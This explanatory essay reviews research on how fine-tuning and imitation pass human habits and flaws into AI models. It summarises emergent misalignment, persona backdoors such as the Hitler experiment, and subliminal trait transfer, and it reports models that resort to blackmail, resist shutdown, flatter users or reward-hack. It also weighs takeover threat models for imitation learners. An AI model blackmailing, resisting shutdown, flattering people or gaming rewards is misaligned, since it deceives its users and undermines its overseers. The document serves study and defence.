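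With *h* = 0.9 and *b* = 1/3, the part in square brackets is 0.70. If the cue appears in one situation in 20, learning the habit lowers the average loss by 0.035. If it appears in one in 10,000, the reduction is only 0.00007, so training does little to teach the habit. The reduction is also small when the habit is close to what the model would have predicted without it. And if the record leaves out the cue, as with the chess clock, the model can't learn when to follow the habit.

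Habits should therefore transfer most easily when they are frequent, visible in the training data and useful for predicting what the person does next. The crowdworkers' stock phrases and the StarCraft players' needless clicks fit this description well. Later training on rewards can remove a habit that lowers the score or leave a harmless one in place.

Deception fits this pattern less well, because it is often rare and the record may not show that it took place. For example, a negotiator might keep telling suppliers that he has a better offer elsewhere. His emails would contain the claim but not show whether the offer existed. A model trained on them would learn to make the claim about as often as he did, without learning when it was true. The model would inherit the bluff if he was bluffing, but even if he had always told the truth, it would make the same claim with no other offer to back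 it up.

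## Does copying one habit bring the rest of the person with it?

Suppose the negotiator who invents better offers also pads his expense claims. If a model learns to imitate him only from his emails to suppliers, its examples of his behavior don't include the padding. It could still acquire the habit if it had learned from other text that people who lie to suppliers tend to cheat on expenses too.

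Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how this could happen in *The Persona Selection Model*. To predict speeches, novels and arguments on web forums, a language model has to learn how different kinds of people write and act. After pretraining, it can therefore continue a text as any of many characters. Later training refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users normally talk to. When a developer fine-tunes the model on new examples, those examples serve as evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. They acknowledge that the idea is older than their essay.

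Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, shows the logic:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the writer of a set of emails is honest, and that a dishonest writer would be ten times as likely as an honest one to produce each email in the training data. After one email the odds are 99 to 10. After three they are 99 to 1,000, so the probability that the writer is dishonest is about 91%. Fine-tuning adjusts weights and does not literally do this calculation, which only illustrates why a narrow set of examples might be enough to shift a model toward a dishonest character.

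If this account is right, a model that copies a habit also picks up whatever it associates with people who have that habit. If the real negotiator is scrupulous about his expenses, the model would acquire a flaw he doesn't have.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

The best-known evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of the answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world.

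*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up by other researchers, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The educational comparison is more informative because someone who writes insecure code for a security class is doing nothing wrong, so the code is no longer evidence of a malicious character. Developers now use this idea as a remedy called inoculation prompting.

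The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests a different explanation: narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. That could account for hostile answers, but it doesn't easily explain another of Betley's experiments, in which a model learned to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did for most of the 1880s. Safety training has nothing to do with the number of states, but a 19th-century character would plausibly both use the old bird names and say there are 38 states.

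Evidence from inside the models also favours the character explanation. Marks and colleagues cite work on GPT-4o in which researchers found a pattern of internal activity that becomes stronger after this kind of fine-tuning. The same pattern appears when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The bad behaviour became more common when researchers strengthened the pattern and less common when they weakened it.

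Still, it is easier to explain a result this way after an experiment than to predict it beforehand. Insecure code could come from a malicious programmer, a careless one or someone making a joke, and these characters would behave differently in other situations. The small datasets described earlier that made a model resist being switched off looked ordinary to the researchers who read them, and they mostly couldn't tell what character, if any, the examples suggested.

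The effect is also far from complete. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested three open models fine-tuned to show it. They asked each model 24 open-ended questions, 50 times each. Clearly harmful answers rose from none to 12.6% in one model, 10% in another and 6% in the largest.

### Ninety harmless facts

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, from December 2025, describes an experiment closer to copying a person. Betley and colleagues wrote 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Each answer was harmless and not enough on its own to identify him, such as one that gave Wagner as the favourite music. After fine-tuning on these answers, the model adopted Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects.

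Weak clues can add up to a near-certain identification. If 40 independent facts are each only twice as likely to be true of Hitler as of anyone else, together they multiply the odds that the person is Hitler by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. That is far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

But the model could adopt the rest of the character only because it had already learned a great deal about Hitler in pretraining. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) uses similar facts for 44 characters who are also famous, from Stalin and Voldemort to Marie Curie and Gandhi. A few dozen facts about an unknown office worker could match thousands of people, and the pretraining data would contain little or nothing about the right one.

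Sturgeon and colleagues tested how fully a model adopts such a persona, using ten historical figures and five general types of people from past eras. They put up to 32 biographical facts in Llama 3.3 70B's prompt, and the model took on the person's identity more often as they added facts. They also fine-tuned the model on 300 answers that Claude had written in character. With a prompt describing the character, the fine-tuned model answered questions about its name, birthplace and occupation in character 98% of the time.

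The researchers next made the model state something false that the person would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether". They told it that many experts disagreed and asked whether it was sure. Separately, they asked questions whose answers depended on the false claim. The table compares the results with those from two other kinds of training.

| How they trained the model | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned as if it were true |
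|---|---|---|
| On 300 answers in character | 14% | 35% |
| On a written account of the character's worldview, then on self-descriptions in character | 62% | 70% |
| To show emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because it involved different false claims, including denials of historical atrocities. The first two rows involved the same kind of claims, and their results differ greatly. A model trained only on someone's answers may sound like that person on many subjects but still abandon their opinions at the first objection.

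### Traits hidden in numbers

In the experiments described so far, the training examples contained a clue to the character. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud and colleagues, reported that a trait can also pass between models through data that seem to contain no clue to it.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure and repeat it with open models. They tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter discards any reply that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of these replies and ask it for its favourite animal. The student sometimes answers cats, although it was never told that it loves them. In one of Cloud and colleagues' tests, the share of answers naming owls rose from 12% to about 60%.

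Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer depends on the teacher and student having the same base model, meaning that they start from the same weights. They also gave a mathematical reason, which applies to a teacher that acquired its trait through training. Suppose this training changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Its output on some input then shifts by about *J*Δ, where *J* describes how the output depends on each weight. If the student takes one small step towards imitating that output, its own weights change in proportion to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. Multiplying the two changes together weight by weight and adding up the results shows whether they point the same way:

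Δ · (*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = ‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher's trait, or at least not away from it, even if the input was only a list of numbers. The argument holds only if *J* is the same for both models, so they must have the same starting weights.

A person shares no weights with a language model, so the argument gives no reason to expect that someone who loves cats would pass this preference on to a model by typing random numbers. A person's data can reveal things unintentionally, as when his spelling suggests where he grew up, but the model can use such a clue only if it has learned what the clue is associated with.

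The result is more relevant when demonstrators secretly use a chatbot, as many of the crowdworkers described earlier seem to have done. If that chatbot and the model in training share a base model, some of the chatbot's traits could pass to the new model through text that looks harmless.

Even between related models, the effect often doesn't appear. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the originals alone. A preference for cats transferred best with a smaller addition and a preference for eagles with a larger one, while a preference for dolphins never transferred. Nothing transferred when they fine-tuned all the weights or when they used Llama 3.1.

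The prompt mattered just as much. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a strong preference for wolves. The training prompt introduced the Qwen model as ChatGPT. The researchers then tested the model with three prompts.

| Prompt during the test | Answers that mentioned wolves |
|---|---|
| Introduced the model as ChatGPT | 98% |
| None | 13% |
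| Introduced the model as Qwen | 1% |

Nief and colleagues call the whole effect an artefact of LoRA. That may go too far, since the effect appears reliably in several OpenAI models and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

### Why some habits spread and others stay put

Developers often struggle to make good behaviour spread. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, so he has no obvious reason to play down how far a character can spread.

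In their blackmail research, Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI passing up a chance to act unethically, in situations that closely resembled their tests. This reduced misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

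They then tried examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. These examples looked much less like the tests, yet they worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples while using about 1/28 as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like examples, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

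The character explanation fits these results fairly well. Many characters might pass up a chance to sabotage a rival, sometimes just because they didn't notice it, but fewer would give a thoughtful explanation of why sabotage is wrong. If this is why the advice worked, a model trained on an executive's memos explaining his decisions should pick up more of his character than one trained on a log of his clicks.

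How far a habit spreads also depends on the habit. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models on unsafe advice about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice about others, such as cooking or home repairs. They did the same with flattery. In most cases the two rates followed a simple rule:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

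Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The slope β measures how strongly the two rates rise together. With α = −1 and β = 0.5, for instance, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe home-repair advice 16% of the time. If the medical rate were 98%, the home-repair rate would be 50%.

Models that learned to flatter users on one topic, such as law, flattered them nearly as much on others, such as finance or sport. Unsafe advice usually spread less, and by different amounts in different models. When the researchers trained models on unsafe advice about extreme sports and tested them on medicine, the slope relating the rates of unsafe advice in the two areas was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four. Training only a model's last three layers made unsafe advice spread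 less but had little effect on the spread of flattery.

A habit can also stay tied to the instructions that accompanied it in training, or it can spread beyond them. OpenAI once rewarded a "nerdy" version of its chatbot for metaphors about creatures, and the chatbot began to mention goblins in other personalities too, where they were out of place. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied why habits spread like this with some instructions and not others. They trained 120 models from two open models, using four habits (including mentioning goblins and flattering users) and 15 instructions, such as "You are a helpful assistant".

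Zhao and colleagues measured how much each instruction changed the model's internal activity compared with no instruction. The bigger the change, the more a habit learned under that instruction stayed confined to it, with average correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. Habits learned under the helpful-assistant instruction spread widely. They think this is because such training changes a default character that influences all the others.

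Researchers first trained a model to respond to a "playful" instruction as it would by default, then taught it to flatter users under that instruction. Without the first step, the model flattered users 26 percentage points more often under the playful instruction than under others. With it, the gap was only 6 points. But training the playful character to resemble one of three other characters also reduced the gap, to between 11 and 14 points, so the default character can't fully explain the reduction.

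These results suggest that if a company fine-tunes a digital twin on one person's data, using an instruction that describes a distinctive individual, that person's habits may largely stay with the twin. If it trains its general assistant on the same data with a standard instruction, the habits are more likely to appear everywhere.

### Can a model recognise the person it is copying?

Most of this evidence comes from synthetic data, not from real individuals. Models generated the number lists, the in-character answers and the ethical advice, and researchers compiled the biographical facts. None of these experiments trained a model on a narrow record of one living person and checked whether it acquired that person's other traits. The training sets were also unusually uniform. A real programmer occasionally leaves a security hole in mostly sound code, which is weaker evidence of bad character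 than 6,000 insecure answers in a row.

A model imitating a real person might also recognise them and draw on what it already knows about them. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) show that leading models can often identify who wrote a single text without web access, other writing samples or a list of candidates. The chess models that identified players from their moves only had to choose among 400 known players. The table shows how often Claude Fable 5.2, the best model tested, was right.

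| Text | Named the author correctly |
|---|---|
| Recent peer reviews in Nature journals | 78% |
| Anonymous peer reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference | 55% |
| New research papers on language processing (naming any co-author) | 46% |
| Recent Reddit comments (naming the username) | 31% |

The model can't have memorised who wrote the roughly 15,000 conference reviews, because neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public. It must have connected each review with other things its author had written.

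The models were better at identifying authors they were more familiar with. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. Claude Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 92% of the stories by writers it described as very familiar, but fewer than 2% of the texts by people it described as completely unfamiliar.

The models identify authors by content as well as style. A peer reviewer's specialism and favourite objections can reveal who he is, and rewriting a text with AI only partly hid the author, because such clues remained. This hardly matters for inherited traits, since a developer who fine-tunes a model on someone's memos supplies both the style and the subject matter.

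However, a model might recognise an author without taking on his character. Desai and colleagues asked the models to name the author, whereas fine-tuning only trains a model to predict the text. The experiment with 90 facts about Hitler suggests that a model may identify the person without being asked, but those facts came from a biography rather than his own writing.

If the same thing happens with ordinary writing, it will affect famous and unknown people differently. A model fine-tuned on a well-known executive's private memos could also pick up his public image, including his critics' exaggerations and traits that appear only in parodies of him. With a contractor nobody has written about, the model would have to fill in what his writing doesn't show from a general type of person, much as the digital twins described earlier resembled stereotypes of their owners' demographic groups.

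## Can the flaws be removed while the skill is kept?

To keep a person's skill and drop the flaws, a developer has to tell them apart, which is often impossible from recordings of behaviour. Suppose a woman always takes the long way home from work. She may enjoy the walk, or she may want to get home quickly and not know the short cut. An assistant should mention the short cut only in the second case, but a recording of her walk would look the same in both.

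Behavioural cloning avoids the problem by copying the route whatever the reason. To improve on the route, a developer has to separate what she wants from how well she pursues it. Researchers call the attempt to work out people's goals from their behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. One way to write the problem is

π = *p*(*R*)

*R* is the reward, or what she wants. *p* is the planner, which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases and false beliefs. π is what she then does in every situation.

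In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that any behaviour is compatible with any reward if the planner, the process that turns a reward into behaviour, is free to vary. This is because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

| What she wants | How she plans | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| A long walk | Well | Takes the long way |
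| To get home quickly | Well, but without knowing the short cut | Takes the long way |
| Nothing in particular | By reflex | Takes the long way |
| To avoid the long way | By always picking the option she likes least | Takes the long way |

Watching her for longer doesn't solve this, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. If a colleague shows her the short cut and she starts using it, most of us would conclude that she had wanted to save time, but she would do the same if she loved long walks and loved following advice even more.

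Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails too, if simplicity means the length of the shortest program that describes an explanation in a reasonable programming language. The absurd explanations in the last two rows are about as short as any. Reversing both the planner and all of a person's wants adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't distinguish someone who wants a thing from someone who wants the opposite and always fails to get it. They also argue, less formally, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include details such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

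Yet people judge each other's mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable, which don't come from observation alone. A developer has to supply such assumptions too, and in the St George's case they came from the law.

A smaller ambiguity remains even when the developer knows exactly how a person plans. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the person's behaviour then determines the reward except for a term that depends only on the situation. This term is rather like a deposit that is later refunded, so it doesn't affect the choices in the recordings.

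### What extra assumptions buy

One option is to assume that people go wrong in a few known ways. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) allowed for false beliefs and temptation. They modelled temptation by dividing the value of anything *d* days away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. With *k* = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so a person takes the $100. Thirty days earlier, they are worth 100/31 = 3.2 and 110/32 = 3.4, so she plans to wait for the $110 and then changes her mind on the day.

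Their program used Bayes' rule to compare many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error, and find which best explained a simulated person's route to lunch. In one test, the person went to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, reaching the café by a detour that avoided the doughnut shop. A program that ignored temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. The full program gave a 59% chance that the person preferred the café.

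That is low confidence, and the human judgements used to check it were no firmer. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of seven points. People were surer about the reason for the detour when they had already seen the person head for the café on other days, and they then favoured avoiding temptation over a liking for long walks.

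A known bias can even make a person's goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward she prefers, so her choice doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist heads for the one she likes more.

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. A program that attributed everything he did to impatience might infer that he enjoys writing late at night, and delete the paper so that he could write it again.

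Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the biases from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. To get around the impossibility result, they also assumed either that the developer knows what the person wants in some tasks, or that the person plans fairly well. They tested this on 12 kinds of simulated people, some of them short-sighted, impatient or overconfident, moving around small grids. The table shows what share of the best possible reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the goals each method inferred.

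| Assumption about how people plan | Share of best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Perfectly | 67% |
| With random errors but no biases | 80% |
| Learned from data, with goals known in some tasks | 90% |
| Learned from data, starting from near-perfect planning | 86% |
| Learned from data, with neither assumption | 3% |

The last row is close to what the impossibility result would predict.

Learning the biases also had a drawback, because it required a neural network that planned only approximately. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, an exact planning program earned 98% of the possible reward, compared with about 87% for the network. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases, but their detailed results are more mixed. The exact program did better for all six kinds of people who acted consistently, including the biased ones.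 But it scored below 10% for two of the six kinds who also made random errors, and it averaged 72% overall. All the demonstrators were simulated, and real people's biases may change from one task to the next.

### Giving more weight to skilled people

Most practical methods don't try to recover what each person wants. The oldest comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rate when observers record different answers about the same patient and nobody knows which is right. The method starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority's, and estimates how often each person disagrees with it. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to people who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

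Suppose one rater is right 95% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The good rater says yes and the others say no, so yes loses a majority vote. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that yes is correct are (0.95/0.05) × (0.4/0.6)² ≈ 8.4 to 1, a probability of 89%.

Dawid and Skene's method can also correct a rater's systematic errors, because it estimates her error rate separately for each true answer. If she calls half of all harmless jokes harmful but never misses a harmful one, the method gives much more weight to her "harmless" ratings than to her "harmful" ones. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 raters whose errors depended on the true category. With three ratings per item, the method recovered 88.1% of the right answers, compared with 79.4% for majority voting.

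Weighting raters by their agreement with other raters fails when they share a flaw. As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, the method assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) calls judging reliability by agreement "a popularity contest for labels". If four out of five raters prefer flattering answers, the method treats their agreement as skill and gives the least weight to the fifth, even though the fifth is right.

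Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, extended the idea from ratings to actions. As *Transcendence* later did, they described a weak demonstrator as someone who knows the best action but picks at random part of the time. They let how often this happens differ from person to person. Training estimates the best policy and each person's skill together, using only the record of who did what. Skill can vary with the situation, so the model can learn washing up from one person and vacuuming from another.

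The method beat its competitors in 21 of 23 settings. It correctly ranked five groups of chess players by skill from their endgames, without using their ratings, though the top two groups were almost tied. Robots trained this way on demonstrations from the robomimic collection put a nut on a rod 66% of the time on average, compared with 62% for the best method that ignored who the operators were. But that average covers seven mixtures of operators. When the researchers used all six operators together, both methods succeeded 78% of the time.

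The method treats low skill as randomness, but a driver who rolls through every stop sign doesn't look random. If most of the drivers do this, the method will identify rolling through as the best action and give lower skill ratings to the few who stop.

### Keeping the demonstrations that work

Developers can also judge demonstrations by their effect on the trained robot. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) first train a robot on all the demonstrations and run it a few dozen times, scoring each run +1 for success and −1 for failure. They then estimate how strongly each demonstration pushed the robot towards the actions it took. Demonstrations that contributed mostly to failures get low scores, and the researchers retrain the robot without them.

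In one task, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, vertically if another book lay on top of it and horizontally if not. In the demonstrations, the horizontal pull usually happened in front of a white background. The robot learned to pull horizontally whenever it saw white, even when there was a book on top, which then fell. Selecting the demonstrations with CUPID raised the robot's success rate from 44% to 84%, with 25 test runs for each figure. All the demonstrations had succeeded, so a supervisor checking them one by one would have found nothing wrong.

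Human grades were also an unreliable guide. On robomimic tasks, a competing method chose demonstrations that people had graded more highly, but robots trained on CUPID's choices did as well or better. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) uses a similar technique, scoring each demonstration by its effect on the robot's predictions for a separate set of examples. It also filters out failed attempts.

CUPID needs test runs with known results. It also keeps or discards whole demonstrations, so it can't separate an operator's good grip from the needless pauses in the same recording. If every operator pauses, there are no demonstrations without pauses to keep.

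### Widening the pool

As the earlier calculation about raters who work side by side suggested, hiring more people helps little if they tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for groups of AI models that applies equally to people. If *N* raters are each right with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them being right, the share who are right varies from case to case with variance

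*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

When the correlation between raters' errors (ρ) is 0.1, both 1,000 and 10,000 raters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. Halving the correlation to 0.05 doubles that to about 20. Finding raters who make different mistakes therefore helps more than adding raters of the same kind.

A small group is still outvoted in a wider pool of raters. Keeping every rating preserves some of the group's influence, as Ali and colleagues' toxicity experiment suggested. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) goes further and lets the developer decide how much influence each group has. Its system models every rater in a dataset individually, and the developer specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. For each new post, the system repeatedly draws juries that fit the description, predicts how each juror would judge the post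 and averages the predictions within each jury. The verdict is the median of those averages.

Suppose a post insults a group that makes up a tenth of the raters. Members of the group rate its toxicity 4 out of 4, while everyone else rates it 1. The ordinary average is 1.3. If the group's ratings are given half the total weight, the average rises to 2.5.

The system makes the developer choose openly which groups get seats, rather than leaving the mix to who happened to be recruited, but it doesn't determine which verdict is right. It also can't represent anyone whose views are missing from the data, and giving seats to different groups doesn't reduce a taste for flattery that they all share.

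### Learning from what happened

When the actual outcome is known, a developer can train a model on it instead of on someone's judgement. Radiologists grade the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays, but Black patients report more pain than those grades would predict. The cause might be something outside the knee, such as stress, or the grades might miss something inside it.

Pierson, Cutler and colleagues trained a network to predict each patient's own pain score from a knee X-ray. They trained it on 2,877 people and tested it on another 1,295, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*. Slides on the study published by the National Academies report that the radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The predictions also accounted for twice as much of the income gap as the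 grades did, and 3.6 times as much of the education gap. Among patients with severe pain, using the network's predictions would double the share of Black patients' knees that qualify for treatment such as a knee replacement.

The network still used the radiologists' skill, because during training it also learned to predict 19 features that they look for in an X-ray. The researchers replaced only the radiologists' final judgement of how bad the knee was, where the problem seemed to be.

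The reasoning is that if a network can predict pain from an X-ray of the knee, the pain must come from the knee. This assumes that the network didn't recognise patients' race from the X-rays and use that to predict pain. The improvement also depended on training the network on a diverse group of patients.

For many decisions, the results are incomplete. St George's could have fitted its program to students' later exam marks instead of the panel's grades, but it had marks only for the applicants it admitted. If the panel had rejected nearly everyone of a certain background, there would have been almost no marks to show that the panel had misjudged them.

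### Asking for the flaw during training

Developers who can't remove a flaw from the data can sometimes stop a model from learning it as a general habit. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add to the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

In the simplest test, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the fine-tuned model answered new questions in English, but still often in capitals.

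Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, which leaves training less to change. In the earlier example, learning a habit that a person follows 90% of the time lowered the loss by 0.70 in the situations where it applied. If the instruction has already raised the model's probability for the habitual action to 85%, learning the habit lowers the loss by only 0.01.

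With the same method, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" substantially reduced the hostile answers that can follow training on insecure code or on two other datasets. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention any fault had no such effect. The models still wrote insecure code, so the method only limited how much that habit affected their other answers.

For the negotiator who invents better offers, the instruction might be "You make up competing bids". The model could then learn his timing and phrasing without bluffing by default. This is untested, since Tan and colleagues used purpose-built datasets rather than records of one person. The developer would also have to know about the bluffing. The protection is incomplete, because telling a protected model "You write insecure code" could still bring out hostile answers on other subjects. The instruction about Spanish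 also made GPT-4.1 worse at learning to write in capital letters.

### Rewards and written principles

Reinforcement learning can make a model better than its demonstrators, as it did for the robots that practised making espresso. It removes a human flaw only if the flaw lowers the reward, which is why AlphaStar kept its harmless clicks. It can also add faults that no demonstrator had. Lewis and colleagues' negotiator learned to fake interest in worthless items, and Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program for the boat-racing game CoastRunners that got a high score by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course. In both cases, the reward differed from what the developers wanted.

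With chat models, the reward usually comes from human raters, so the model picks up their shared tastes again. Some developers therefore replace part of the rating with written principles. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model uses a list of principles to choose between pairs of answers, and its choices replace human ratings of harmlessness. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude, which explains how the model should behave and why. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, training on documents that described the constitution's values helped to reduce blackmail.

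Written principles have an advantage over ratings in avoiding flaws that people show but wouldn't defend. Raters may choose the more flattering of two answers, but few would write a rule that an assistant should flatter its users. A written rule is also easier to criticize than thousands of separate ratings.

The drawback of written principles is that they shift influence from many raters to the few people who write them, who also have blind spots. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people partly overlook their own biases, and that what people say they value can change with the order of the questions. The model also has to interpret the principles, and its interpretation may reflect biases from pretraining.

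Replacing raters with a clear text is an improvement if their job was to apply the designers' judgement, because the text does this more directly. But if the raters were there to represent the public, replacing them removes that representation. Coyne recommends splitting the rating task into separate qualities and choosing a procedure for each. For example, a developer might use specialists to check facts and a representative sample of the public to judge what is offensive.

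### Matching the method to the error

| Kind of error | Method most likely to help | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Averaging, or choosing the likeliest action | Enough examples |
| One rater's consistent lean | Weighting by estimated skill | Ratings of the same cases by others who don't share it |
| Misleading patterns in a set of demonstrations | Selecting demonstrations by their effect | Test runs with known results |
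| A view that is outvoted | A wider pool or a chosen jury | Raters who hold the view, and a decision on its weight |
| A shared flaw with measurable effects | Training on outcomes | A measure of the right outcome |
| A shared flaw that someone can describe | Inoculation prompting or written principles | Someone who recognises the flaw |

The methods in the first two rows can make a shared flaw worse because they reward agreement. A developer should therefore look for shared flaws before using these methods, for instance by having outside specialists check a sample of the answers the raters agree on. The specialists would also miss a flaw that they share and that leaves no measurable trace.

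## Would a faithful copy of a person be a safe AI?

A developer who can't find every flaw in a person might copy the person anyway. Ordinary people make mistakes and sometimes lie, but none of them has ever destroyed humanity. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue from this in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that, although some kinds of advanced AI could cause human extinction, a model trained only to imitate people very probably would not.

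### The argument from good imitation

No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. An AI that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one. But an advanced imitation learner is likely to imitate people well, because its training pushes it towards behaviour indistinguishable from theirs. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who expects such a model to cause extinction needs to explain carefully how the training would fail.

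The conclusion covers only the risk of extinction. A faithful copy of a swindler would still cheat people, and the program at St George's denied people interviews because of their surnames, even though it posed no threat to humanity.

Cohen and Hutter answer six explanations of how the training might fail, taken from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, David Krueger, Gwern Branwen and a group led by Evan Hubinger. Some of these writers were describing a possibility without predicting it. The table summarises five of the explanations.

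| How an imitator might become dangerous | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|
| Part of the model has to choose what to think about, and it might seize the world's resources to make better predictions | Its choices have only ever affected the model's own calculations, so it has no reason to treat them as affecting anything else |
| The model might explain its training data as a broadcast by distant beings, who will later insert harmful "mistakes" | A simpler explanation leaves out the beings and takes the data straight from the world |
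| The model might continue a story in which an AI takes over | Human authors can't write a plan that would work in the real world, so neither would an imitation of them |
| Predicting human plans requires a planner inside the model, which might plan a takeover | It would plan only as thoroughly as people do, and nothing inside the model would carry out its plans |
| A hidden agent inside the model might imitate people during training in order to act freely later | The agent would add nothing to the model's accuracy, so training would tend to wear it away |

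Cohen and Hutter admit that their last reply is not decisive, partly because it depends on the design of the network. The reply about stories assumes that the model is no more capable than the authors it imitates. That isn't guaranteed, since some of the chess models described earlier played better than every player they had learned from.

### A planner without the limits

The sixth objection comes from *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019). People plan, so a model that predicts their decisions well has probably learned something like their planning. But people plan only so far ahead and want only so much of anything, and the model might learn to plan without these limits. For example, a model that imitates a shop manager who orders enough stock for the season might keep ordering more, however much it had.

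Training might favour a version of the person without her limits because it is simpler. "Do whatever best achieves this goal" is a shorter description than "do what she would do to achieve it", because the second has to include her laziness, scruples and blind spots.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the model also has to fit the data. Suppose the description of the unlimited planner is 20 bits shorter, which makes it about a million times (2²⁰) more plausible at the start. If each recorded decision is half as likely under unlimited planning as under human planning, this advantage disappears after 20 decisions. After 40, human planning is about a million times more plausible. A model that combines human planning in most situations with unlimited planning in a few would be less plausible at the start than human planning throughout, because it is more complicated.

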